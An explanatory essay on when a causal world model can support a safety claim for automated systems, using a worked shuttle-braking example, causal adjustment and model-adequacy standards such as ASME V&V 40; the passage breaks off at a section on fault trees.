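# When a causal world model can support a safety claim in a declared operating context

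## World models, safety claims and declared contexts

A world model represents a system and its surroundings, and predicts what follows from an action or a change in conditions. It can be a few equations for a braking vehicle, a physics simulator with roads and traffic, or a neural network trained on driving logs. Engineers use world models because they cannot test everything on the real machine. For example, they cannot drive a bus towards people in every kind of weather to find out when it fails to stop. They test such cases in the model instead, so some of their conclusions about the bus depend on the model being right.

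Regulators have begun to ask about that dependence. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the virtual tools they test it with must meet strict credibility criteria. A simulator can compute correctly and still fall short of such criteria if it suits some other purpose better than the safety claim it has to support.

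### A shuttle that must stop for a pedestrian

A safety claim states that a named system keeps a named harm within a stated limit under stated conditions. A general statement that the system is safe can't be checked because it specifies no harm, limit or conditions. As an invented example with round numbers, an automated shuttle runs through a town at up to 50 km/h and has to stop for a pedestrian standing in its lane. Its safety claim might be that on the town route, in daylight, in dry weather or rain, the shuttle hits a pedestrian standing in its lane in no more than one of 100,000 such encounters.

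The stated conditions make up the declared context, which the developers fix in advance. In driving, this is usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

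Such a list is always incomplete, so it matters how one treats the conditions it leaves out. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM. The restrictive mode treats anything unlisted as outside the domain, and the permissive mode treats it as inside. The shuttle's context does not mention fog, so under the restrictive mode the claim does not apply on a foggy morning. Under the permissive mode it does apply, although perhaps nobody has analysed that condition.

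Road users' behaviour is also part of the context. Under a proposal for the UN guidance, listed in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, a developer who moves a vehicle to a new area may not need to change the existing domain if the area falls within it. But the developer would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or road users' behaviour differ from those the vehicle has been shown to handle.

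A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe in its declared context. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry taken from a defence standard, calls for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Both this entry and the British standards body's entry for automated vehicles, BSI's *safety case* (2023), tie the argument to one application in one operating environment. The new UN regulation does the same, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, separates the claims about the system, the evidence, the inferences from evidence to claims, and the context that limits the claims. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt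 any of these a defeater.

Verifiable requirements, near the bottom of a safety case, are demands on the system or a component that a defined test, analysis or proof can show to be met or not met. For example, a test crew with a track and a tape measure can check the requirement "From 50 km/h, on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the shuttle shall come to rest within 22 metres of the point where its sensors first register a pedestrian". "The shuttle shall brake promptly" is not verifiable because it sets no measurable limit.

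### A small causal model

To get from these requirements to the claim about pedestrians, the engineers need to describe how weather, road and vehicle affect one another. A structural causal model does this with variables and functions, where each function states how one variable gets its value from its causes. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) gives the general form as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ). PAᵢ stands for the "parents" of Xᵢ, which are its direct causes in the model, and Uᵢ stands for background influences that the model does not explain. The sign := shows the direction of causation, with the left side taking its value from the right. For example, rain makes the road slippery, but gritting the road does not stop the rain.

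Six variables will do for the shuttle:

- **Weather** := dry or rain, from background causes alone.
- **Friction** := 0.7 if dry, 0.4 in rain.
- **Visibility** := the distance at which the sensors register a pedestrian, 60 m if dry and 30 m in rain.
- **Speed** := 50 km/h when visibility is 60 m. When it is 30 m the controller slows to 30 km/h in nine encounters out of ten and, through some unexplained fault, stays at 50 in the tenth.
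- **Stopping distance** := 0.5 × speed + speed² / (2 × 9.81 × friction), with speed in metres per second. The first term is the distance covered in the half second before the brakes act, the second is the braking itself.
- **Collision** := yes if the stopping distance exceeds the visibility, otherwise no.

Suppose the shuttle meets a pedestrian 1,000 times and it rains in 200 of those encounters. The model then gives these results:

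| Encounters | Weather | Speed | Visibility | Stopping distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | dry | 50 km/h | 60 m | 21.0 m | no |
| 180 | rain | 30 km/h | 30 m | 13.0 m | no |
| 20 | rain | 50 km/h | 30 m | 31.5 m | yes |

The operator is behind on the timetable and wants to switch off the slowing rule and run at 50 km/h throughout. The logs contain 820 encounters at 50 km/h, 20 of which ended in a collision, a rate of 2.4%. This rate understates the danger of switching off the rule, because the controller slows the shuttle in the wet, so most encounters at 50 km/h happened on dry days. With the rule off, the shuttle would also run at 50 km/h in all 200 rainy encounters and would hit the pedestrian in every one. The collision rate would then be 20%, about eight times the logged rate at 50 km/h.

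The 2.4% comes from observing speed, and the 20% comes from setting it. Setting a variable from outside is an intervention, written do(speed = 50). To compute its effect, we replace the function for speed with the constant 50 and leave the other functions unchanged. On the graph, this removes every arrow into speed, so speed no longer carries any information about the weather. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) states that the two answers differ whenever the variable and the outcome share a common cause, called a confounder, that the analysis has not controlled for. Here the confounder is weather. More logs of the same kind would only make the 2.4% estimate more precise.

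Observed collision rates can also overstate the risk. In the logs, 10% of the encounters with 30 m visibility end in a collision. If something cut the sensors' range to 30 m in all weathers and the controller responded as it does in rain, 100 of the 1,000 encounters would take place at 50 km/h, but 80 of those would be on dry road, where the shuttle stops in 21 m. Only the other 20 would end in a collision, which is 2% of all encounters. The rate in the logs is higher because poor visibility always came with a wet road. An engineer who doesn't know the causes therefore has no safe rule of thumb for correcting an observed rate.

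### What safety engineers do with the model

The same six equations can serve quite different purposes. To derive requirements, for example, the engineer runs the model backwards, solving the stopping equation for the highest speed from which the shuttle can still stop. With 30 metres of visibility and a friction coefficient of 0.4, that speed is a little under 49 km/h. A team might then require a hard limit of 45 km/h in rain, which reduces the stopping distance to about 26 metres.

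Verifying a design is the reverse process, in which the engineer starts with a given design and checks whether the harm stays within its limit for every combination of conditions in the declared context. The original shuttle fails this check by a metre and a half in the bottom row of the table. The size of the shortfall does not change the result of the collision equation, but it does affect the speed at which the shuttle would hit the pedestrian, here roughly 12 km/h. A claim about serious injury would therefore need a further variable for impact speed.

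*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models, says the value of testing a system in simulation depends on whether the simulated conditions cover the operating domain and whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under test. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI’s Next Big Policy Challenge* illustrates the need for independence with developers who train a vehicle in a simulated city and then use the same simulation to verify that it is safe. If the simulation underestimates how slippery roads get in rain, the vehicle learns on roads with too much grip and is then tested with the same error.

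Finally, a runtime monitor checks during operation that the safety claim's assumptions still hold. The shuttle's monitor might estimate friction from wheel slip and compare it with the 0.4 assumed in the stopping calculation. The model used for this must run quickly and rely on quantities the vehicle can measure on board. A detailed tyre simulation may be useless here even if it is excellent for deriving requirements.

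### Prediction and assurance

Most work on world models in AI has aimed to build agents that anticipate what will happen and plan accordingly. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, separates this aim from safety assurance. Prediction estimates how the world is likely to develop, while assurance builds justified confidence that a system stays acceptably safe in its intended context, including when sensing degrades or an assumption fails. Zou observes that operational assumptions, uncertainty bounds, causal dependencies and safety constraints are often not part of the predictive model.

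One reason to expect this is that training usually rewards getting the common cases right. A predictor that always gave "no collision" would be correct in 98% of the shuttle's 1,000 encounters, but worthless for the claim. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, describe the same problem at an unprotected left turn. The most likely outcome is a clear crossing, but whether it is defensible to accelerate depends on the pedestrian who may step out from behind an obstruction.

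A learned model can also discard information that the safety claim depends on. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the model compresses the history of observations and actions, hₜ, into an internal state zₜ = e(hₜ). From that state and a candidate action, it predicts the next state and observation, along with quantities such as reward and safety cost. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. If the shuttle's model learned mainly to predict punctuality, it could represent a wet road and a wet road covered in leaves as the same state, since both give the same arrival time as long as nobody steps into the road. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) raises a further problem for learned video models, judging it unlikely that image analysis alone can yield reliable models of how objects behave and interact.

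The model also omits some hazards entirely. Its six equations do not include a parked van, so the model treats a pedestrian stepping out from behind one as impossible. If this happened ten metres ahead, the shuttle would cover seven of those metres before its brakes acted. Uncertainty estimates would not solve this problem because, as Ma and colleagues point out, better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents.

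This may not require a new kind of model, since engineers have always kept their assumptions in documents beside the simulator. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may carry explicit validity assumptions, while a learned one carries assumptions about its data and how far they generalise. Zou does not call predictive research misguided, and the post argues from examples, without an experiment to show how often the missing information leads to a bad safety decision. Zou's more practical concern is consistency. Hazard analysis, simulation, runtime monitors and the safety case often draw on different models, and each may define the operating limits differently. If "rain" means only drizzle in the simulator but includes cloudbursts in the monitor, the shuttle can drive in conditions nobody tested even though the documents for both are in order. As one remedy, *Structural Causal World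 Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes putting the causes, limits and constraints into a single formal model.

### The argument from model to system

Whatever form the model takes, anyone who uses it to support a safety claim relies on an argument with three premises:

1. In the model, the system keeps the harm within the stated limit throughout the declared context.
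2. The model is adequate for this claim in this context.
3. The declared context holds while the system operates.

The real system therefore keeps the harm within the limit in operation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes pairing a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. It aims for a quantitative form of the first premise, and warns that designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time".

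The shuttle's safety argument can fail at any of the three premises. The original design fails premise 1 because the model itself contains the 20 collisions. Premise 1 holds with a 45 km/h limit in rain and a controller that always applies it. But if wet leaves lower the friction coefficient to 0.2, the real stopping distance is about 46 metres, compared with 26 metres in the model and a visibility of 30 metres. Premise 2 is then false, although the calculation was correct. Premise 3 fails if the operator sends the shuttle out in snow, which the declared context excludes, even if the model is good for dry weather and rain.

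Computation or proof can establish premise 1, and operating rules and monitoring can establish premise 3. Premise 2 is harder to establish. For the argument to be valid, "adequate" must mean that if the harm stays within its limit in the model, it also does so in the real system, across the whole declared context. More runs of the model cannot establish this, because each run only provides facts about the model.

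Engineers therefore have to argue piece by piece, from outside the model, that it is adequate. They must judge it against the stated claim, regardless of its accuracy elsewhere. The causal structure has to be correct wherever the claim depends on an intervention. The parts of the model must not contradict one another, and each needs evidence. The validity envelope is the range of conditions, actions and time horizon for which there are grounds to trust the model for this claim, and it has to cover the declared context. The shuttle's friction values do not meet that last condition in autumn, because "rain" in the declared context includes rain on fallen leaves, and the model has no value for it.

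## Validity as adequacy for a stated purpose

Whether the shuttle's model is valid depends on what it is for. Suppose the model uses a friction coefficient of 0.4 for rain, while the real value on the town's wet roads varies between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the surface and the tyres. For the claim about pedestrians, this is a safe simplification, because on most wet days the real shuttle stops sooner than the model predicts. For a second claim, that a car with worn tyres following the shuttle will not run into the back of it, the same simplification would be unsafe, because a shuttle that stops sooner leaves the car less room to stop. From 45 km/h, the model predicts that the shuttle will stop in about 26 metres. If the real coefficient for the shuttle is 0.6, it stops in under 20, leaving the driver behind almost seven metres less than the model predicts.

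Climate scientists have treated their models this way. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

### A cruder model that serves the claim better

Adequacy is different from accuracy, though people easily confuse them. Suppose the shuttle team has two models of braking in rain. The detailed one simulates tread, water depth and road texture, and predicts each stopping distance to within 10% either way. The crude one uses a single friction value of 0.4, the lowest that the test crew has measured in rain. On a typical wet day, with friction at 0.5, the shuttle needs 26.6 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The crude model predicts 31.5 metres, which is 18% too long, so the detailed model is more accurate.

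The team wants to know whether the shuttle may run at 50 km/h in rain, when its sensors register a pedestrian at 30 metres. On the most slippery wet surface it needs 31.5 metres to stop, so the speed is unsafe, and the crude model correctly rules it out. If the detailed model errs by its full 10% in the wrong direction, it predicts about 28 metres, and the team approves a speed at which the shuttle would hit the pedestrian. The direction of a model's errors matters more for this claim than their size, and the crude model is conservative, meaning that it allows every dangerous behaviour the real system can show within the declared context.

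The team could still use the detailed model if it added a margin of about 11% to the predictions to cover the 10% error. But it would then have to show that the error stays within 10% for worn tyres and deep puddles too, whereas the crude model needs evidence for only one number. If that number is wrong, as it would be on wet leaves, the crude model also fails. The crude model is also worse for planning a timetable, because it would slow the shuttle on many days when the road had plenty of grip.

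Calibration, which means tuning a model's parameters until its output matches measurements, does not establish that the model is adequate for its purpose either. Suppose the crew measures a single stop from 50 km/h on a dry track, and the shuttle takes 21.0 metres. A delay of 0.5 seconds with a friction coefficient of 0.7 reproduces this distance, but so does a delay of 0.7 seconds with a coefficient of 0.87. If the second pair is correct, a model using the first will still predict this dry stop correctly. In rain, with friction at 0.4, that model predicts a stop from 48 km/h in 29.3 metres, while the real shuttle needs 32.0. The model's delay is too short, and its error in dry friction no longer offsets this.

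### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

Cancelling errors are part of a broader argument by Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They were writing about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, some of which government agencies used to judge the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They use "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where one can establish every component independently.

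Models of natural systems are open because modellers know the input parameters only incompletely, average over blocks of rock and so lose whatever happens at a smaller scale, and rely on measurements that already depend on assumptions about instruments and materials. There is often no simple way to tell whether a failed prediction is due to the main hypothesis or to some auxiliary assumption. Even if a prediction succeeds, a different model might have produced the same output. Concluding that the model is true would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it is raining because someone who promised to stay at home if it rained is at home.

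Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model's basic conception is more likely to be sound when more observations, and more varied ones, agree with it. They call this support confirmation, and it is always partial. They are more critical of the practice of tuning a model to half of the data and checking it against the other half, because the check usually fails and the modellers then tune the model again. They also cite a review of five studies that revisited supposedly validated groundwater models years later. None had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or had not foreseen how it would change.

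Not everyone accepted this. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential, others thought it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated. Part of the dispute is about words. Engineers mostly use "verification" to mean checking that software solves its equations correctly, and Oreskes and colleagues agree that the closed mathematical parts of a model may be verifiable. Their argument therefore applies to the second premise of the safety argument, that the model is adequate, and not to the first, that the system keeps the harm within its limit in the model.

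A model can support a safety claim without being true, though. The crude braking model is false on most wet days but still gives the right answer about 50 km/h. A team of waste-repository researchers had proposed that a model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", in that case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate. They also question a hydrologist's advice to relax the performance criterion when a model cannot meet it, and ask who decides what is acceptable. These are good objections to a badly chosen purpose, but they are weaker when developers fix the claim and the declared context in advance, because a regulator can then dispute the claim separately from the model.

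### Parker's definition

The philosopher Wendy Parker has worked out what adequacy means in most detail. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, starts from the observation that modellers usually know some of their assumptions to be false from the outset, so there is little point in testing whether the model is true. They should test the hypothesis that it is adequate for a purpose, and Parker defines this in two ways:

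- A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a type of use if, in uses of that type, the purpose is very likely to be achieved.

A type of use consists of certain users, a method and a range of circumstances. Safety claims need the second definition, because a model can be right once by luck. For the shuttle, the purpose might be to decide correctly whether a design has at most one collision per 100,000 encounters. The type of use would be the team's engineers applying the six equations, with measured friction values, to the town route in daylight, dry or wet. Parker leaves open how likely "very likely" has to be, because that depends on how much is at stake.

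A model can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how well it represents its target. One of Parker's examples is a set of very accurate equations that are too complex for their users to draw an explanation from. Another is a model with a simplification that amplifies common errors in the starting data. That model might succeed if its users estimated those data better.

Parker also discusses a real model, which Haasnoot and colleagues built in 2014 to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. They had to explore many policies within a five-year programme, so the model had to be fast as well as sufficiently accurate. One of their checks used records from past years to test whether the model correctly placed the water in a key set of lakes above or below the level at which serious damage begins. For ranking policies, this mattered more than predicting the exact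 level.

A definition tied to users is hard to apply when the people who produce something do not know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that this separation between producers and users can prevent adequacy from being a good standard of evaluation. A tyre laboratory that publishes a table of friction values has much the same problem. It can't judge whether the table is good enough for a claim about pedestrian safety that it has never heard of, but it can publish the conditions under which it measured the values.

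### Experimental frames and validity frames

Simulation engineers can record such conditions formally in an experimental frame, which Zeigler (2026), in *Experimental Frame–System Under Test (EFSUT)*, defines as a specification of the conditions under which somebody observes a system or experiments with it. To study how lightning ignites forest fires, for example, one might choose the variables lightning, rain, wind and smoke. A more refined frame would add the moisture of the vegetation and the amount of unburned material. The modeller derives the frame from the question, then looks for the simplest model that meets the frame's requirements.

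Zeigler orders frames by derivability. A frame is derivable from another if one can obtain its data by selecting, adding up or coarsening the other's data. For the shuttle, a frame that records impact speed is more demanding than one that records only collisions, because an engineer can tell whether there was a collision from the impact speed but cannot work out the speed from a record of collisions alone.

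An experimental frame belongs to a question, whereas the later idea of a validity frame belongs to a model and records the contexts in which its results are good enough. *Exploring Validity Frames in Practice*, by Van Mierlo, Oakes and colleagues, builds one for an electrical resistor modelled with Ohm's law. In the model, current rises in proportion to voltage, but the real component also heats up, so its current departs from that proportion. The frame contains the property of interest, the outside factors that influence it, the experiments and the procedure for comparing results. From these, the paper derives that at an ambient temperature of 50 °C, with a tolerance of 0.001 amperes, the model is valid up to 48.1 volts. This limit changes with the temperature and would also change with the tolerance, so even a measured range of validity depends on a decision about how much error the user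 can accept.

Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames*, compare two models of a resistor at five temperatures and allow an error of 0.1 ohms. A model with constant resistance passes at four temperatures and fails at 180 °C, while one that includes the effect of temperature passes at all five. Where both are valid, they prefer the constant-resistance model because it takes less computation. They infer that this model is valid from 31 to 144 °C, although they tested only single points in that range.

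A validity frame is a written record of the validity envelope. Like the list of conditions in an operational design domain, it covers only the factors that somebody thought to include.

### The steps of ASME V&V 40

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned these ideas into a working procedure with V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its November 2023 guidance for device makers on this standard. The agency explained the procedure's nine steps in a webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024).

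The manufacturer first states the question of interest, which must be about the real world and as precise as possible. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The FDA's example for a metal implant is whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading.

The context of use comes next. It describes the model's role in answering the question, including whether other evidence will also count. It is different from the declared context, despite the similar name. For the implant, the manufacturer might combine simulations with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor.

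The third step rates model risk, the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk has two components. Model influence is the weight given to the simulation relative to other evidence, and is high if there is no other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of harm to the patient if the answer is wrong, and does not depend on the model. If the shuttle's six equations were the only support for the pedestrian claim, both ratings would be high. If the team used the same equations only to choose which stops to test on a track, their influence would be low.

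The risk then determines how demanding the evidence has to be. In the next three steps, the manufacturer chooses the kinds of evidence, sets a level of rigour for each (one test sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis), and argues in advance that the plan would suffice. The manufacturer can ask the FDA to comment on this plan. The last three steps are to gather the evidence, judge whether it supports this use of the model at this level of risk, and write the report.

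This process does not produce a credibility score. In the webinar, the FDA's Brent Craven said that the standard prescribes no quantitative value for the end result and that the decision often comes down to a justification. That leaves room for opinion, but the manufacturer has to write down the question, how much the decision relies on the model, and the consequences of a wrong decision before the results come in. This makes it harder to change the purpose afterwards to fit the model.

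The FDA's device guidance covers models built on physics or known mechanisms and excludes those based purely on statistics or machine learning. For hybrids, the agency recommends separating the two parts as far as possible. Its guidance for drugs is broader. *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), an international guideline that the FDA adopted in June, uses concepts from V&V 40 and includes machine learning among its methods. It ties model risk to answering a specific question and advises against treating that risk as intrinsic to modelling. A 2025 FDA draft on AI models for drugs begins with the same three steps. These documents are recommendations, and companies may propose other approaches.

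### The diabetes simulator

The FDA had made a decision of this kind ten years before the standard appeared. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor and uses an algorithm to set how much insulin a pump delivers. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test these algorithms on animals before testing them on people.

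Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator that could replace these animal trials. Its equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body after a meal, and it also models the sensor and the pump. It has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who differ in parameters such as how strongly they respond to insulin. A developer connects an algorithm to each virtual patient and checks how often glucose goes too low or too high.

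In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of automatic insulin-control algorithms. In the terms of V&V 40, the question of interest was roughly whether an algorithm is safe enough to try on people under medical supervision. The simulator had to expose bad algorithms at least as well as an experiment on a few animals, whose metabolism differs from a human's, but it did not need to predict a particular person's glucose.

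Developers still had to run clinical trials to show that an algorithm works in patients, because the acceptance did not cover that. Boris Kovatchev, Claudio Cobelli and their colleagues, who developed the simulator, warned that good performance in it does not guarantee good performance in people. The first version did not include exercise, which can lower glucose sharply, and its virtual patients responded to insulin in the same way all day. An algorithm could therefore do well on all 300 virtual patients and still give too much insulin to somebody who went for a run. A 2013 version simulated low glucose better and added glucagon, the hormone that raises it. A later version let the response to insulin vary over the day.

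The model's influence was high in the accepted use because it replaced all the animal data. But clinicians at the bedside could step in when glucose fell, which limited the consequence of a wrong decision. If a company offered the same simulations as its only evidence for unsupervised use at home overnight, the equations would be just as accurate, but the consequence of a wrong decision would be much greater. The FDA could therefore consistently accept the first use and refuse the second.

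### Whether anyone can know adequacy in advance

One objection to Parker's definition is that if a model is adequate when its use achieves the purpose, the only way to find out seems to be to use it and wait. For the shuttle, this would mean operating it and counting collisions with pedestrians. The team would need about 300,000 encounters without a collision to be 95% confident that the collision rate is below one in 100,000 encounters, and by then the team would have little need for the model.

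The first reply is that adequacy for a type of use depends on what would happen in such uses, even if they never take place. A fire door can be adequate before there is a fire, and its maker can have evidence that it is. Parker describes several sources of evidence about a model's adequacy. A model's construction may be enough to rule it out. Engineers can tell without running a climate model that it cannot show how ocean currents will change if its ocean is a single slab with no internal motion. They can also test components separately, or test the whole model on a related case. To assess a model of a radioactive leak at a reactor, they might check how well it reproduces the spread of other substances in other places. But if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results give only weak support.

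These methods are better for rejecting models than for accepting them. Parker concedes that it will sometimes remain unclear whether a model is adequate, and suggests falling back on an easier purpose, such as showing what could happen instead of predicting what will. The shuttle team could stop predicting the collision rate and use the model only to set an upper limit on the stopping distance. This is legitimate only if the team also narrows the claim in the safety case to match. Otherwise, the team has changed the criterion to suit the model, which is the practice Oreskes and colleagues criticized.

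The FDA's procedure answers part of the objection, because the adequacy of the plan and of the results are both judged before the agency decides on the device. It does not provide a rule for combining the findings, and Haasnoot and colleagues did not have one for the Rhine model either. As Parker points out, they called the model fit for purpose after a series of favourable answers, without explaining why those answers together were enough.

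The objection is correct that nobody can be certain in advance, but it does not show that all models are equally doubtful before use. A safety case has to work with differences in the strength of evidence anyway. The shuttle team's hardest task, which Haasnoot and colleagues left out, is to explain why its measurements of wet friction include the slipperiest surface on the route, however many measurements it has.

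## Getting the causes right

A model can match every measurement from the town route and still wrongly predict the effect of a change nobody has made yet. Brake lights on the cars ahead reliably predict a slowdown, but taping over them would not prevent it. Most safety claims involve a change that has not been made yet, because a new vehicle or speed rule replaces part of what produced the data. To predict the effect, a model must include the variables that matter, with each arrow pointing from cause to effect. It must also include anything that affects both what the engineers change and the harm they want to prevent, and its mechanisms must keep working the same way when something else changes.

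### Holding 50 km/h in fog

Take an invented road network on which fog covers 10% of the distance driven. In clear air all drivers do 50 km/h. In fog they do 50 for only 5% of the distance and slow down for the rest. Over 1,000 million kilometres, the records look like this:

| Conditions | Distance (million km) | Collisions per million km | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 50 km/h | 900 | 1 | 900 |
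| Fog, 50 km/h | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Fog, slower | 95 | 2 | 190 |

A manufacturer is planning a vehicle that always holds 50 km/h and wants to know how dangerous that speed is. The records cover 1,000 million km of driving, including 905 million km at 50 km/h, where there were 1,000 collisions, or about 1.1 per million km. But only a twentieth of the recorded driving in fog was at 50 km/h, and the planned vehicle would drive through all of the fog at that speed. Over the same 1,000 million km, it would have 900 collisions in clear air and 2,000 in fog, or 2.9 per million km.

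Slowing down in fog cuts the collision rate to a tenth. But drivers only slow down in fog, so the records even make slowing down look harmful, with 2 collisions per million km among the slower drivers.

The two calculations can be written as formulas. Y is the number of collisions per million km, E[Y] its average, X the speed, and Z the conditions, either fog or clear air:

- **Observing 50 km/h:** E[Y | X = 50] = Σ_z E[Y | X = 50, Z = z] × P(Z = z | X = 50) = 1 × 900/905 + 20 × 5/905 ≈ 1.1
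- **Setting 50 km/h:** E[Y | do(X = 50)] = Σ_z E[Y | X = 50, Z = z] × P(Z = z) = 1 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9

The second line is the adjustment formula. Both lines use the same collision rates and differ only in their weights. Fog makes up 0.55% of the distance drivers cover at 50 km/h, but 10% of the total distance.

The formula is valid only if the rate of 20 would also apply to the new vehicle. People who drive at 50 in fog today may do so mainly when the fog is thin. Fog density would then be the variable that matters, but a simple entry of "fog" doesn't record it, and 2.9 would be too low. The rate of 20 could also be too high if the new vehicle has a radar that detects obstacles in fog better than human drivers do.

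An engineer must also choose which variables to adjust for. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) applies Judea Pearl's back-door criterion. Under this rule, none of the chosen variables may be an effect of speed, and together they must block every path between speed and collisions that begins with an arrow into speed. Fog meets both conditions, but stopping distance fails the first because it is an effect of speed. Comparing only journeys with equal stopping distances would leave out one of the main ways speed causes collisions.

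Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can also create an association that does not exist on the road. Suppose people file a report after a journey only if the vehicle went too fast or a sensor failed. Every reported journey without speeding then involves a sensor failure, so speeding seems to protect the sensors. An engineer therefore can't simply adjust for every variable in the database.

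Learned world models that take an action as input face the same difficulty. Ma and colleagues point out that driving data contain outcomes only for the actions drivers took, and that conditioning a prediction on an action does not by itself identify what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. A model trained on these records will predict 1.1 for a vehicle at 50 km/h if its inputs don't include the fog. If its camera images show the fog, it could in principle learn the rate of 20, but only from 0.5% of the total distance.

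### Effects that data can settle or only bound

An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the recorded data together allow only one value for it. The 2.9 is identifiable when the records include fog. If nobody had recorded the fog, the data would show only 905 million km at 50 km/h with 1,000 collisions, and 95 million km at lower speeds with 190. Requiring every vehicle to hold 50 km/h changes nothing for the first group, so it still has 1,000 collisions. The second group's rate at 50 km/h is unknown. If we call it q collisions per million km, the overall rate is (1,000 + 95q) / 1,000, or 1 + 0.095q.

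Since q can't be negative, the overall rate is at least 1. If the engineers assume that slowing down never made a journey more dangerous, q is at least 2 and the overall rate is at least 1.2. An upper limit on q has to come from outside the records. If the engineers can justify a limit of 50, the overall rate is at most about 5.8. The correct value of 2.9 is within this range, but another ten years of the same records would not narrow the range.

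Some effects remain unidentifiable even when the records include fog. Suppose the manufacturer considers a vehicle that always drives slowly. Nobody in the records drives slowly in clear air, so the adjustment formula has no rate to use for the 90% of the distance driven in those conditions. If slow driving in clear air is no more dangerous than driving at 50, the overall rate lies between 0.2 and 1.1. A short trial of slow driving in clear air would help estimate the missing rate.

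Even a perfect experiment leaves some causal questions unanswered. Suppose that in a severe track test, a vehicle hits a dummy in 70% of runs at high speed and 50% at low speed. The share of high-speed collisions that the lower speed would have prevented depends on how the outcomes at the two speeds are related. If the lower speed never causes a collision that the higher speed would have avoided, the share is 20 out of 70, or 29%. If the outcomes are independent, it is 35 out of 70, or 50%. The highest share compatible with the two rates is 50 out of 70, or 71%. Each run happens at only one speed, so no number of runs can show which share is right.

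In *WorldKernel*, Rovai (2026) asked the language model Claude a question about an abstract treatment, using these two percentages. It answered 0.40 in all five attempts, which is a possible value, but so are 0.29 and 0.50. Rovai then generated 300 random causal models and asked for the same kind of quantity in each. In 28% of them, the language model gave a number that no causal model consistent with the data could produce. A simple statistical method that assumed independence always gave a possible value, but its average error was still 0.18, compared with 0.23 for the language model.

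In another of Rovai's examples, a treatment affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable. Even with complete experimental data, the direct effect could lie anywhere from −0.381 to +0.187, so the data do not determine whether it is harmful or helpful. The language model answered −0.09 each time. Rovai's method returns the whole interval, which contained the correct value in all 300 models, as expected, because it includes every possible value.

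Few safety claims depend on what would have happened in an individual run, though accident investigators do ask such questions. Howard and Kunze (2024), in *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction*, consider a car that overtakes while another accelerates towards it, and ask whether they would have collided but for either driver's action. For a claim about collision rates, the 28% is mainly a warning about predictors that give one number where the data allow a range. If the records omit the fog, the safety case should use the unfavourable end of the range, about 5.8, or state which assumption narrows the range.

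Even the 2.9, which uses collision rates from the data, depends partly on the engineer's assumption that nothing besides fog influences both speed and collisions. *Grasping Causality* explains that an arrow only allows for a possible influence, so the causal information lies in the missing arrows. Reviewers should therefore ask for the reason behind each missing arrow.

Howard and Kunze find that structural causal models are still rare in autonomous vehicles. They base their causal graph on established knowledge of motion, control and planning, partly because driving data may not suit methods that search for causes automatically. Their model calculates speed by taking the speed a moment earlier and adding the acceleration times the time elapsed. They use the same equations at every step, which works only if the mechanisms stay the same over time. Brakes that overheat on a long descent would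 violate this assumption, unless the model included their temperature.

### Fault trees and slippery roads

Safety engineers already use a kind of causal diagram, the fault tree. It starts from a failure of the whole system and works down through AND and OR gates to basic events, such as a broken sensor. To calculate the probability of the failure, analysts usually assume the basic events are independent.

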